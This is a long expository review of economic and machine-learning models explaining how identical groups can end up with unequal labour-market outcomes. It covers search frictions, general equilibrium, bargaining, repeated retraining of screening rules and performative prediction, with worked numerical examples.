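These figures illustrate Proposition 7. In every equilibrium where firms look only for greens and some workers train, there are fewer unemployed skilled reds than unemployed skilled greens, even though the red unemployment rate is higher. If skilled reds were as easy to find as skilled greens, firms would look for reds, who are cheaper to hire. So the pattern can't survive if equal numbers of reds and greens train regardless of the rewards. If half of each group could train for free and the other half couldn't train at all, for example,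 there would still be as many skilled reds as skilled greens, and firms would start looking for reds.

Mailath and colleagues contrast their model with theories of statistical discrimination, but Gu and Norman (2020), in *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination*, count it as an early dynamic model of statistical discrimination. Both views are defensible, because a firm learns nothing from the colour of a worker it has met, but can use colour as a good guide to where trained workers are.

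### How much firms have to search

When firms ignore colour, firm search and worker search affect wages, unemployment and training only through their sum. A colour-blind market could therefore move from job applications to headhunting without changing any of these outcomes.

The balance between searching by firms and searching by workers matters once firms look for only one colour. If firms looked only for greens and workers did no searching, a trained red would never meet a firm, so skill would be worth nothing to reds. Proposition 8 shows that when firms do nearly all of the searching, an equilibrium in which they look only for greens always exists, provided that some people can train cheaply enough.

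Even a little firm search can matter if many people's training costs are close to the value of skill, because a small change in rewards then changes many decisions about training. By Proposition 10, any amount of firm search above zero can support an equilibrium in which firms search only for greens, if costs are bunched tightly enough between the value of skill to greens and its value to reds. Proposition 9 compares markets with the same colour-blind equilibrium. If firm search is strong enough to put the colour-blind value of skill between the two groups' values, some distribution of training costs preserves that equilibrium and adds one in which firms search only for greens. The colour-blind outcome alone therefore doesn't show whether a market also has an equilibrium that excludes reds.

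The training costs need not be bunched very tightly. In the invented example, where firms do 60% of all search, the pattern in the table holds if every training cost is between 3.55 and 11.54 and half of them are below 8.51.

Mailath and colleagues suspected that employer search was growing. American law restricts what an employer may ask applicants about matters such as health, religion and family, and they thought firms would get such information indirectly through recommendations from existing employees. *Hunting for talent* (Black, Hasan and Koning, 2024) used a nationally representative survey of 10,000 workers to estimate that the share of US workers hired through recruiting did rise, from 4.9% in 1991 to 14.3% in 2022. The share was larger among more skilled workers and those with LinkedIn profiles, which suggests that cheaper ways of finding people may have contributed more than legal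 limits on questions.

That is well below the 60% in the invented case. If firms did 14.3% of the searching and total search stayed the same, skill would be worth 9.31 to greens and 7.35 to reds when firms looked only for greens. The all-or-nothing pattern would require every training cost to lie between those two figures, although milder versions can persist with some costs outside the range. However, Mailath and colleagues also counted informal referrals as firm search, and a survey question about recruiting may miss many of these.

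### Who gains from the exclusion of reds

Unlike the favoured group in Coate and Loury's model, greens in the invented case would lose a good deal if the other group caught up. Skill is worth 11.54 to them while firms ignore reds and 8.51 once firms search for everyone. Greens have this advantage both because firms direct all their search at them and because the reds who would have competed with them for vacancies have given up training. There is only one colour-blind equilibrium, so skill cannot be worth 11.54 to everyone in a colour-blind equilibrium.

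Any policy that changes what happens to reds therefore also affects greens, who may have a lot to lose.

Firms also gain in this example. The value of a vacant firm rises from 3.19 to 3.85, and the share of all workers in skilled jobs rises from a fifth to a quarter, although half of the workforce trains in both cases. Firms waste part of their search on untrained workers when half of each colour has trained, but they can avoid this by searching only for greens when all greens and no reds have trained.

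The reds' loss depends on their training costs. If these are all very close to 8.51, reds lose almost nothing, because skill was worth barely more than it cost them. If costs instead range from 3.55 to 11.54, with half still below 8.51, some reds lose much more. A red who can train for 5 would have gained 3.51 by training in the colour-blind market, but now doesn't train. The few who train for free in the modified example lose even more, because their skill is worth 3.50 instead of 8.51.

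Mailath and colleagues could not prove that greens always gain when firms ignore reds. Greens find jobs more easily, but firms also have a supply of low-wage red workers who come to them, which could make firms bargain harder with greens. The paper's proof has two steps, and the first is incomplete.

The first step is to check whether, with the numbers of trained reds and trained greens held fixed, a switch to searching only for greens makes greens better off and reds worse off than in a colour-blind market with the same total number of trained workers. The second step, Proposition 11, shows that if so, then once people can adjust their training, greens do at least as well as in the colour-blind equilibrium and reds do no better.

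Mailath and colleagues checked the first step by computer over a wide range of search intensities, interest rates, death rates and numbers of trained workers, and it held throughout. Their algebra is enough to establish it when all greens and no reds train, as in the invented case. So there is good reason to think that greens never lose, but there is no general proof.

However, greens may gain very little. If few people train in the colour-blind market, skill is scarce and valuable. When firms then start looking only for greens, all the greens train and compete with one another, which can remove nearly all of their advantage. Mailath and colleagues construct a case in which greens are almost no better off than before and reds almost no worse off, even though the two groups now do entirely different work.

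Mailath and colleagues conclude that discrimination may be necessary for a skilled labour market to open at all (Proposition 12). Suppose training costs everyone 11.2 in the invented case. If firms ignore colour, skill is worth at most 10.87, so nobody trains and there is no skilled sector. If firms search only for greens, skill is worth 11.54 to a green even when every other green has trained, so all greens train.

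That conclusion relies on the assumption that a firm can double its rate of finding greens by ignoring reds. Mailath and colleagues note that real firms can't control so precisely whom they meet, and that asymmetric equilibria could still exist if such targeting were imperfect or slower. The benefit to firms has little to do with colour itself. With a public register of trained workers, firms would know where to look without excluding anyone.

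### Which group firms favour

With equal numbers of reds and greens, nothing in the model favours either colour, so for every equilibrium in which firms look only for greens, there is a matching one in which they look only for reds. The model deals only with steady states, so it doesn't explain how a market gets into one pattern rather than another.

Mailath and colleagues say that these equilibria are more likely to exist if firms search for the majority. This is probably because, by Proposition 7, firms will keep to one colour only if it provides more unemployed skilled workers than the other, and a larger group can do this more easily. Minorities would then be more likely to be the victims, which Coate and Loury's model can't explain. But the formal results cover only groups of equal size. Mailath and colleagues call the extension to unequal groups straightforward but tedious, and leave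 it out.

Firms may concentrate on the group with higher training costs if the difference in costs is not too large, and the extra attention can lead more of that group's members to train. Where higher training costs reflect lower natural ability, the less able group would then have better wages and jobs, so anyone who inferred ability from those outcomes would rank the groups in the wrong order.

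Mailath and colleagues suggest that exclusion could also make reds differ from greens over time, for example by reducing reds' opportunities to search and raising their training costs, which would strengthen the original pattern. They call this a possible "poverty trap" but do not model it.

### How well the model fits

Unlike the earlier theories, the search model predicts unemployment among skilled members of the disadvantaged group. Mailath and colleagues note that in theories of statistical discrimination, workers in that group may earn less but can all find work at the going wage. They argue that real discrimination typically goes along with persistent unemployment.

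The basic search model only partly matches data on American workers. It predicts both a wage gap and an unemployment gap between trained workers of the two groups. In a 2012 review, *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, Lang and Lehmann point out that the wage gap between Black and white workers disappears at high skill levels, and that none of the search models explains this. An unemployment gap remains among the highly skilled. This pattern is closer to a variant that Mailath and colleagues discuss, in which the law requires equal pay but firms still search only for greens.

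## 2004 to 2024: identical groups that diverge because they share a market

In *A general equilibrium model of statistical discrimination*, Moro and Norman (2004) link the groups' fortunes through the wages that competing firms pay, rather than through firms that look for only one group. As in Coate and Loury's model, firms meet every worker and test them all imperfectly. But each firm now needs workers for both a complex task, which only trained workers can do, and a simple task, which anyone can do. A firm produces nothing unless it has people doing both.

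### Groups that specialise

Competition pushes each worker's pay to what the firm expects that worker to add to output:

simple-task wage = output added by one more simple-task worker

complex-task wage = p × output added by one more qualified complex-task worker

where p is the probability that the worker is qualified, given their group and test result.

When more members of one group train, firms have more people for the complex task, so an extra complex-task worker adds less to output and an extra simple-task worker adds more. Both changes make training less rewarding for the other group. They also make it less rewarding for the group that trained more, but employers now put more trust in that group's good test results, which can outweigh the loss. One group may then train heavily and the other little, each because of what the other does.

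This result requires both that the test is imperfect and that firms need two kinds of work. If firms could see who had trained, they would pay trained workers of both groups the same. If total output were just the sum of the output from the two tasks, one group's outcomes would again not depend on the other's.

In Moro and Norman's numerical example, output is the square root of the product of complex and simple work, the groups are equally large, and the test is correct two times out of three. A tenth of each group would train even without a reward. If firms ignore group membership, the only equilibrium has 26.9% of each group training, and workers earn 0.380 after a good test result and 0.279 after a bad one.

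In another, asymmetric equilibrium, 54.8% of one group trains and only the willing tenth of the other does. Someone in the second group with a good result has an 18% chance of being qualified, so firms give everyone in that group the simple task, at a wage of 0.307. In the first group, the wage is 0.576 after a good result and 0.307 after a bad one. Unlike in Coate and Loury's model, members of the second group could not escape by all expecting better of one another, because training isn't worthwhile for the rest of them as long as the first group behaves as it does.

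Moro and Norman prove that if there is only one colour-blind equilibrium, the group that trains more is better off on average under discrimination than in that equilibrium. In the example, even members of that group who never train are better off. Their expected payoff is 0.397, compared with 0.313 in the colour-blind market and 0.307 for untrained members of the other group.

The disadvantaged group usually does worse than it would in a colour-blind market, though it can do better. If training costs are high enough, nobody trains in the colour-blind market and it produces nothing. With costs 0.05 higher than in the example, there is still an asymmetric equilibrium in which 39% of one group trains and both groups earn something.

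The dominant group's gain gives it a reason to want discriminatory laws, a reason it would not have if the groups were separable. Moro and Norman argue that the group may need such laws most when it is small. Without them, complex-task workers would be so scarce that firms would give promising members of the other group complex tasks despite the poor odds, and the discrimination would not sustain itself. In their example, this happens once the dominant group is less than 21.2% of the workforce, which is also when it gains most from keeping the complex task to itself.

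### Equal skills and unequal pools

In Moro and Norman's model, the disadvantaged workers actually end up less skilled. Gu and Norman doubt that this explains the gap between men and women, since women now get more education than men. They also cite research by Derek Neal and William Johnson suggesting that Black Americans have stronger incentives to acquire skills than white Americans, whereas in the standard models the disadvantaged group has weaker ones.

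In Gu and Norman's model, skills are fixed and the qualification rate π is the same in both groups. High-tech firms pay more but can use only qualified workers, while low-tech firms can use anybody. Each unemployed worker meets one firm per period. If it is a high-tech firm, it interviews the worker and sees a noisy score. Firms are free to enter either sector, so if both sectors operate, they must be equally profitable. Unqualified workers accept any offer, and qualified workers only have to decide whether to take a low-tech job when they meet a low-tech firm or stay unemployed and wait for something better. Workers who take a low-tech job can't look for another until it ends.

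High-tech firms meet only job seekers, so they judge an applicant by the share of qualified people, q, among the unemployed in the applicant's group. When qualified members of a group accept low-tech jobs, they leave this pool and q falls. High-tech firms then demand a higher score from the group's applicants. This lowers its qualified members' chances of getting a high-tech job and gives them a good reason to accept low-tech jobs.

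Gu and Norman's numerical examples use the same score densities as the example market, and the same gain and loss of 1 from good and bad hires. The threshold is therefore 1 − q, and if a share h of firms is high-tech,

chance of a high-tech job per period = h × q(2 − q)

for a qualified worker. Workers accept low-tech jobs if this chance is below a cutoff that depends on pay, on how long jobs last and on how patient workers are. The cutoff is the same for both groups.

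A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. There are equal numbers of men and women, and half of each group is qualified. A high-tech job pays 1 per period, a low-tech job pays 0.68 and unemployment pays nothing. Each job has a 10% chance of ending in any period, and workers value next period's income at 95% of this period's. High-tech firms identify and dismiss unqualified workers after one period. A hire is worth 0.353 to a low-tech firm. Under these assumptions, the cutoff is 36%.

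| | Firms ignore sex | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified share of the whole group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Qualified share of the unemployed | 49% | 55% | 40% |
| Score needed for a high-tech job | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Chance of a high-tech job per period, if qualified | 36% | 40% | 32% |
| Qualified workers who accept a low-tech offer | about a third | none | all |
| Qualified workers who hold high-tech jobs | 56% | 80% | 35% |
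| Unemployment rate | 16% | 18% | 14% |

The last two columns describe a single equilibrium, in which half of firms are high-tech. Men and women are equally skilled in the population as a whole, but an employer who tested applicants would find a real difference between them. Compared with the first column, a qualified unemployed man's expected lifetime income is about 3% higher and a qualified unemployed woman's is about 2% lower.

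Like training in the older theories, turning down a dead-end job improves employers' view of the whole group, but the person who does it bears the loss alone. In the model, women have the same tastes and abilities as men and are responding correctly to worse odds, but an outsider might misread their choices. The Richmond Fed's *SaMMF Workshop* (2020), a summary of research that includes this paper, notes that people commonly explain women's occupations by a taste for certain job amenities, lower confidence or a greater dislike of risk.

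### When equal treatment is unstable

In the first column of the table, qualified workers are indifferent about low-tech jobs, and some accept them while others refuse, which economists call mixing. With a single group, this balance can survive a small disturbance. If q rises a little, a small fall in the share of high-tech firms brings the chance of a high-tech job back to 36%.

Once firms can see which group a worker belongs to, that adjustment no longer works. Men and women face the same mix of firms, so if the pool of unemployed men becomes even slightly better than the pool of unemployed women, no share of high-tech firms can put both groups' chances at exactly 36%. At least one group must start accepting every low-tech offer or refusing every one, which moves its pool further from the other's.

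Gu and Norman conclude that equal treatment of this kind can't be stable. They infer this from what workers would choose after a disturbance and do not trace the market's path over time. The argument also applies only where workers are indifferent between accepting and refusing low-tech jobs. In one of their single-group examples, 25% of all workers but only 16.5% of the unemployed are qualified. Every qualified worker refuses low-tech jobs, because the chance of a high-tech job is 26% per period and refusing is worthwhile above 18%. A slight difference between two groups' pools of unemployed workers would not change anyone's decision.

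Under the conditions of Proposition 6, there is a colour-blind equilibrium with mixing. Close to it are asymmetric equilibria that replace the mixing with a split between the groups, in which women accept every low-tech offer and men refuse them all. These exist only for some relative sizes of the two groups, because firms must still find the two sectors equally profitable. Men's refusals make the high-tech sector more profitable and the low-tech sector less so, and women's acceptances offset this.

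The proof works even if the single-group market has only one equilibrium, so discrimination need not come from two groups settling at different equilibria of the same market. The invented case above can't show this because it has two other colour-blind equilibria, one with no high-tech firms and one where every qualified worker refuses low-tech jobs. Some markets have only the mixed colour-blind equilibrium, but the resulting gap between groups may be tiny. In one such market, where three quarters of each group are qualified and 99% of firms are high-tech, qualified workers make up 26.9% of unemployed men and 26.6% of unemployed women.

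The latest version of the paper dates from April 2020, and Jiadong Gu's page at the UNC Department of Economics lists it as under revision.

Some experimental evidence supports the more general idea that competition makes equal treatment fragile. *Discrimination in the labour market* (2017) describes a laboratory test of Coate and Loury's model in which participants played employers and workers. Employers did not discriminate systematically when the groups did not compete, but they did when workers from different groups competed for the same job, where equal treatment was in theory no longer a stable equilibrium. In the working-paper version, *Discrimination in the Labor Market*, a substantial minority of employers refused to discriminate even when doing so would have earned them more.

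### Markets in which both groups lose

*Racial Discrimination in Labor Markets with Posted Wage Offers*, by Lang, Manove and Dickens, describes a market where discrimination raises profits and lowers everyone's wages, including the favoured group's. Firms in the model advertise a wage and must pay it to whomever they hire. Each worker can apply for only one job, without knowing how many others will apply. If a firm has both Black and white applicants, it picks a white one, either because it considers white workers very slightly more productive or because it breaks ties that way.

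Black workers therefore avoid jobs that white workers are likely to want. Some firms respond by advertising wages just low enough to deter white applicants, and the workforce becomes completely segregated. Firms that employ Black workers pay less but fill their vacancies less often, so both kinds of firm earn the same profit.

If a worker produces 100, a tenth of workers are Black and there are 92 applicants for every 100 firms, everyone who finds a job earns 61 without discrimination. With discrimination, white workers earn 58 and Black workers 37, even if they are equally productive. A firm's expected profit rises from 23.5 to 26.3. White workers lose because some firms switch to hiring lower-paid Black workers, which leaves fewer jobs for white applicants.

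With the same numbers, a Black applicant has a 77% chance of finding work and a white applicant 63%, but in the United States Black unemployment is higher. Lang and colleagues could reverse this result by assuming that some workers of each race are more patient than others, so that patient Black workers compete with impatient white ones for better jobs. In their example, Black workers then earn about 8% less than white workers and have an unemployment rate about 20% higher.

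The result is also fragile when the groups are equally productive. If firms learn how well each applicant suits the job before choosing, exact ties can disappear. The discriminatory equilibrium then disappears too if suitability varies in the same way in both groups. Masters (2013), in *Statistical discrimination from composition effects in the market for low-skilled workers*, argues that with equal productivity the model amounts to a taste for white workers. Lang and colleagues reply, in effect, that even a vanishingly small taste can produce a large pay gap.

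Masters's own model correctly predicts the direction of the unemployment gap without any such taste. Lang and Lehmann had concluded in their review that no existing model explained the racial difference in unemployment rates. As in Gu and Norman's model, the mechanism is the quality of the unemployed pool, but here only firms' hiring choices change that quality, not workers' decisions. An interview either reveals a worker's productivity or is inconclusive. Firms hire white applicants after an inconclusive interview and reject Black ones. Some unproductive white workers therefore find jobs and leave the pool, while unproductive Black workers all stay in it. This makes white applicants more likely to be productive, which justifies the firms' different treatment of the two groups.

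Masters fitted the model to Americans over 25 without a high school diploma, using data from 2000 to 2007:

| | White workers | Black workers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly productive share of the group | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Highly productive share of the unemployed | 52.7% | 29.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 6.87% | 13.42% |

With these values, hiring someone after an inconclusive interview is profitable if at least 31% of the group's unemployed are highly productive. The share among unemployed Black workers is just below that, so a modest increase would end the pattern. Masters chose several of the model's values to reproduce the unemployment rates, so the close match shows that the mechanism could be large enough to matter, but not that it caused the gap.

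If firms treated everyone as they treat white applicants, unemployment would be 6.32% in both groups. White workers thus lose slightly from discrimination, unlike the dominant group in Moro and Norman's model. The fitted model has no equilibrium in which firms are strict with the white majority and lenient with the Black minority, which gives a reason why the smaller group is the one that suffers.

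### Equal skill and unequal bargains

Unequal pay can persist even if firms know all candidates are equally good. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2024) models a firm and a candidate who meet and bargain over how to divide the value the job creates. They take turns making offers, with a coin toss to decide who starts. Delay shrinks the value they can share, and either side can pay a cost to leave and find someone else.

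The inequality comes from threats. If everyone expects one type of candidate to settle for little, a firm has no reason to offer them more, and a candidate who holds out faces delay or another firm with the same expectation. The two types affect each other because a firm's alternative to hiring one candidate depends on what the other type would accept. Kamp and Fish prove that the largest possible difference between the two types' shares is

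(δ − τ) / (1 − τp)

where δ is the fraction of value left after one round of delay, τ is the cost of leaving and p is the proportion of candidates who belong to the better-paid type. With δ at 0.9, τ at 0.1 and equal numbers of each type, one type can get 90% of the value and the other 6%. But an equal split is also an equilibrium, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one outcome over another.

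Kamp and Fish studied a learning algorithm in a simpler game, with two players and no option to leave, to see how bargainers might arrive at an unequal split. After each round, the algorithm calculates how well every possible strategy would have performed so far and picks the best one, after applying a penalty for differing from a fixed reference strategy. If the game allows only one offer, both sides settle on the lowest of three numbers: the first offer, the least the candidate would accept at the start, and the candidate's reference value. A candidate who starts out willing to accept 20% therefore ends up with at most 20%.

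With two rounds of offers, the same firm can start by offering half to each of two equally skilled candidates and end up giving one almost nothing and the other almost everything. The two candidates begin with different bargaining strategies. The algorithm would produce a gap between groups only if these initial strategies differed by group. Kamp and Fish mention one possible reason they might, a social norm that discourages women from negotiating.

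The models reach unequal outcomes from different starting assumptions:

| Model | What firms cannot see | What workers choose | Do the groups' skills end up unequal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coate and Loury | Who has trained | Whether to train | Yes |
| Mailath and colleagues | Nothing, once they meet a worker | Whether to train | Yes |
| Moro and Norman | Who has trained | Whether to train | Yes |
| Gu and Norman | Who is qualified | Whether to accept low-tech jobs | No, but the unemployed pools differ |
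| Lang and colleagues | Nothing relevant | Where to apply | No |
| Masters | Productivity, if the interview is inconclusive | Nothing that matters | No, but the unemployed pools differ |
| Kamp and Fish | Nothing relevant | How to bargain | No |

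## 2017 to 2026: a retrained model takes the employer's place

Most of the economic models do not specify how employers form their beliefs about a group. Computer scientists supplied a procedure in which an institution fits a screening rule to data, people respond to the rule, and the institution refits it to the results. The employer's belief becomes a quantity that the institution recalculates with each refit.

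### Group reputation and the cost of training

Hu and Chen (2018) gave an early version in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, first circulated in 2017. Workers in their model invest in education, then enter a temporary job, and later compete for permanent ones. More education makes a worker more likely to be qualified. The cost of education depends on the worker's ability, which has the same distribution in both groups, and on the group's reputation, meaning the share of its members who have recently done well in skilled jobs. A better reputation makes education cheaper, because members of a successful group have better access to resources.

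Suppose firms ignore group membership and hire everyone whose education reaches a single standard. New hires from both groups are equally likely to be qualified, so the rule treats similar applicants alike. But education costs more for members of the group with the worse reputation, so they need more ability to reach the standard. Fewer of them are hired, the group's reputation stays low, and the next generation faces the same high costs. Hu and Chen show that the gap can persist under this rule, and they propose a temporary hiring constraint to close it. Their loop works through costs, so it can continue even if employers hold no beliefs about the groups. However, it needs an initial difference in reputation, which the model takes as given.

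### The loop as repeated fitting

Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, stayed closer to Coate and Loury. They kept the applicant's decision about whether to train, but replaced the employer's threshold with any rule a computer might fit, using any number of the applicant's features. They also allowed those features to relate to skill differently in different groups. A recommendation letter, for example, may describe equally capable men and women in different terms.

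Two rates describe how a rule treats a group. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the group's qualified members whom the rule accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of its unqualified members whom the rule accepts. If acceptance is worth w, a person trains when

w × (TPR − FPR) > cost of training

The group's next qualification rate is therefore G(w(TPR − FPR)), where G again gives the share of people who train for a given gain from training. The institution then refits, picking the most profitable rule across all groups at their current qualification rates.

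Together, the two steps turn today's qualification rates into tomorrow's:

π(t + 1) = Φ(π(t))

Here π is a list of rates, one per group, and Φ means refitting the model and then letting people respond. An equilibrium is again a fixed point, this time of Φ.

A perfect rule breaks the loop, as a perfect test does in Coate and Loury's model. Liu and colleagues prove that if one rule can accept every qualified person in every group and nobody else, only one equilibrium has any trained people, and in that equilibrium every group reaches the rate G(w).

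A nearly perfect rule is almost as good as a perfect one, at least for a single group and an institution that gains as much from a good decision as it loses from a bad one. Suppose some rule misclassifies at most 2% of qualified people and at most 2% of unqualified people, and between 20% and 80% of the group is qualified at the start. The proof then implies that training is worth at least 90% of w after the first fit. An institution can check from its data whether such a rule exists.

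### Retraining in the example market

In the example market, the rule is far from perfect. Suppose a screening model estimates the share of qualified applicants, sets the most profitable threshold for that estimate, and is refitted after each new cohort decides whether to train. Assume the employer learns whether every applicant was qualified, including those it rejected.

The first two rows of the table below show a single group with its own threshold, starting from the beliefs of 25% and 30% used earlier. The last two show a model that ignores group membership and applies one threshold to two groups, which start with 60% and 20% of their members qualified.

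| Starting point | Estimate | Score needed | TPR | FPR | Gain from training | Share who train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group, low estimate | 0.25 | 0.75 | 44% | 6% | 0.375 | 20% |
| One group, higher estimate | 0.30 | 0.70 | 51% | 9% | 0.42 | 60% |
| Two groups of equal size | 0.40 | 0.60 | 64% | 16% | 0.48 | 60% of both |
| Low group is 90% of applicants | 0.24 | 0.76 | 42% | 6% | 0.365 | 20% of both |

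In every row, one retraining produces an equilibrium. The refitted model estimates 0.2 or 0.6, and later cohorts respond in a way that keeps the estimate there. A difference of five percentage points in the first estimate becomes a lasting difference of 40 points in skill, and every later refit is accurate.

The group-blind rows show that sharing a model links the groups even without competition for jobs, because each group's record helps set the other's threshold. Groups with separate thresholds don't affect each other in this market. With equal numbers, the pooled estimate of 0.4 lies above the tipping point of 0.276, and both groups rise to 60%. If the low group makes up 90% of applicants, the pooled estimate is 0.24, and the other group loses its advantage as well. The outcome changes once the low group exceeds about 81% of applicants.

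Ignoring group membership lowers the employer's profit at first. When the groups are of equal size, the employer earns an average of 20 per 100 applicants with separate thresholds but only 16 with a common threshold of 0.6, because good and bad hires from the low group cancel out. Profit under the common threshold rises to 36 after the next cohort has trained and the employer has refitted the model. An employer that compared the two policies over a single hiring season would choose separate thresholds, which preserve the gap between the groups. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) reports a similar contrast in a different model of repeated selection. In that model, short-term fairness can greatly reduce the decision-maker's payoff even when the groups are nearly identical, while some simple long-term policies remove disparities with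 little loss.

Liu and colleagues point out that if features relate to skill in the same way in every group, and costs are the same, any common rule leads all groups to the same qualification rate. A gap between identical groups can therefore last only if the model can treat them differently. A model may still be able to do this without data on group membership. If an applicant's school and postcode together revealed their group, a flexible model fitted to the two groups above would in effect set thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, and the gap would remain.

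### When groups need different rules

A common rule can also create a gap if the same score means different things in different groups. Liu and colleagues give an example in which every qualified member of group A scores above 0.4 and every unqualified member scores below it, while the dividing line for group B is 0.8. No single cutoff therefore separates qualified from unqualified members in both groups. Acceptance is worth 0.6, and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

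With a common cutoff of 0.4, 60% of A's members train but only 30% of B's do, because the rule accepts half of B's unqualified members. With a cutoff of 0.8, 60% of B's members train but only 20% of A's do, because the rule rejects two thirds of A's qualified members. Both outcomes are stable. A cutoff of about 0.57 would lead 43% of each group to train, but almost any small change in those rates would move the most profitable cutoff to 0.4 or 0.8.

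Separate cutoffs solve this problem, and 60% of each group then trains. Liu and colleagues prove that whenever each group has a perfect rule of its own, using separate rules does not lower any group's qualification rate. If there is also no single rule that is perfect for every group, using separate rules raises at least one group's rate.

Refitting does not always lead to a stable rule. In another of their examples, the groups are mirror images of each other, and the institution loses more by accepting an unqualified person than it gains by accepting a qualified one. It then does best with the rule that suits the group with fewer qualified people. That group responds by training more and ends up with more qualified people than the other, so the next refit switches to the other group's rule, and the cycle repeats.

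Separate rules can do harm if even the best rule for a single group makes many mistakes. In the example market, the low group stays at 20% with its own threshold but rises to 60% when it shares one with an equally large group at 60%. Liu and colleagues ran a simulation based on US credit data to see whether this could happen with realistic scores.

The data came from a 2007 Federal Reserve report with aggregate figures for a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003. People counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. For each racial group, the researchers fitted one curve to the scores of people who had repaid and another to the scores of those who had defaulted. The two curves overlapped so much that no cutoff score came close to separating repayers from defaulters. The rest of the simulation was based on assumptions. The researchers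 assumed that applicants chose whether to pay for the means to repay a loan, such as job preparation classes, and that those who did always repaid while the others always defaulted.

When training costs were spread evenly, separate rules raised the final qualification rates of white and Asian applicants and lowered those of Black and Hispanic applicants, but by less than three percentage points. The effects were much larger in two runs that had only Asian and Hispanic applicants and costs clustered around two levels (0.57 and 0.63 in one run, 0.57 and 0.74 in the other). If the starting rate was too low or too high, separate rules left one of the groups training far less than it would have under a common rule.

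The researchers chose those bunched costs so that one group would have more than one stable rate under its own rule. The simulation therefore shows that real score distributions are noisy enough to allow a lock-in if costs are suitable. It can't show how often borrowers face such costs, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it as policy advice.

### Performative prediction

The loop is a special case of a wider problem in machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's first example, a bank's model predicts that an applicant has a high risk of default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

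Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed source of data. In performative prediction, the data depend on the model in use, so a model with settings θ produces a distribution D(θ). Retraining means finding the settings that would have done best on the data from the previous model:

θ(t + 1) = the settings with the smallest error on D(θ(t))

A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller error when each is tested on the data it would produce. A simplified version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues shows how much a stable model can differ from an optimal one.

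Suppose there are two equally common types of borrower. If predictions had no influence, 60% of the first type and 40% of the second would repay. The model predicts rates of 50% plus θ and 50% minus θ, and each percentage point of θ raises the first type's true rate by 0.3 points and lowers the second's by the same amount. If θ starts at zero, successive refits give 10, 13, 13.9 and 14.2 points, and it settles at 14.3. The model then predicts repayment rates of 64.3% and 35.7%, which match the true rates. The gap between the types has grown from 20 points to about 29.

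The model with the smallest average squared error uses a θ of 25 points. It predicts rates of 75% and 25%, while the true rates are 67.5% and 32.5%. Its forecasts are exaggerated, but they push the two types further apart, which makes each borrower's behaviour easier to predict. An institution that cared only about predictive error would therefore prefer this 35-point gap between the true rates. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call reducing error by changing behaviour steering, as opposed to learning.

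They compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data at such a point never contradict the model. Anyone can test for stability by collecting current data, refitting the model, and checking whether the new fit is better. In the example market, a group at 20% and a group at 60% both pass this test. The test doesn't show how a different model would perform after people had responded to it. Accuracy is no better as a guide. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however predictions affect the data, but also that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

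Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions. If the theorem applies to each of two identical groups, both must end up at the same point, whatever the model's first estimates were. Unequal outcomes can therefore lock in only if the data respond more strongly. In the example market, the response is this strong at the tipping point, where a tiny change in the threshold leads another 40% of the group to start or stop training.

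*Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) applies these ideas to Coate and Loury's model. An employer who just keeps refitting its hiring policy ends up at a stable policy, which is an equilibrium of the original model. An employer who anticipates how workers will respond chooses an optimal policy. If the test separates qualified from unqualified workers very well and wages are high enough, identical groups can remain far apart under stable policies but end up almost equal under any optimal one.

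In the example market, an employer that is large enough for its own policy to affect who trains, and that anticipates this effect, would lower the low group's threshold from 0.8 to 0.4.

The advantage of looking ahead also depends on the groups not affecting each other. Somerstep and colleagues simulated a more complex market in which competition over wages and output tied the groups together and training cost the groups different amounts. Employers who looked ahead still tended to get a more skilled workforce, but the gap between the groups was about as large as under stable policies, and workers were on average worse off.

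### Gaps that start by chance

Retraining can preserve an initial gap between two groups, but if the groups are identical, something else must create that gap. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) ask whether luck is enough. They model admission to a college that always judges applicants correctly, though the places could be any scarce opportunity that helps people succeed. The model has no retrained classifier and no decisions about training.

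Two groups of equal size each contain "high" and "low" types. The college has places for a share α of the population, less than half, and admits high types first. It gives people of the same type the same chance of admission, whichever group they belong to. A student who attends produces a high type in the next generation with probability p. A high type who does not attend produces one with a much smaller probability, and a low type who does not attend never produces one.

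If these rules are the same for everyone, gaps between the groups fade. Both groups tend towards a share αp of high types, which is 27% if the college has places for 30% of people and succeeds with 90% of them. At that 90% rate, the formulas imply that a small gap halves in about five generations. If the college succeeds with 99% of its students, halving the gap takes about 48 generations, because the group that is ahead loses few of its high types.

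New gaps keep appearing, though, and they can be large in small populations. With places for only 10% of people and about ten people in each group, the largest gap over 100 generations was typically close to the maximum, where one group has all the high types. With about 100 people in each group, it was about half the maximum. In very large populations, chance gaps almost disappear. Pokharel and colleagues therefore think luck matters more for prestigious fellowships or promotions within a firm than for university admissions.

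A small extra benefit to the leading group can stop the gap from fading. Its members who miss out on college might become high types slightly more often, perhaps because they know more successful people. If this adds three percentage points to their chances, the formulas give about 35% high types in the leading group and about 20% in the trailing group. If it adds 15 points, the trailing group ends up with no high types.

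Pokharel and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where ability varied continuously and each group had 500 members. Without the extra benefit, each group received about half of the places in the long run. When the extra benefit averaged 0.06, compared with a benefit of 1.0 for attending college, the leading group received about 60% of the places. When it averaged 0.24 or more, that group often received over 70%. Adding places reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

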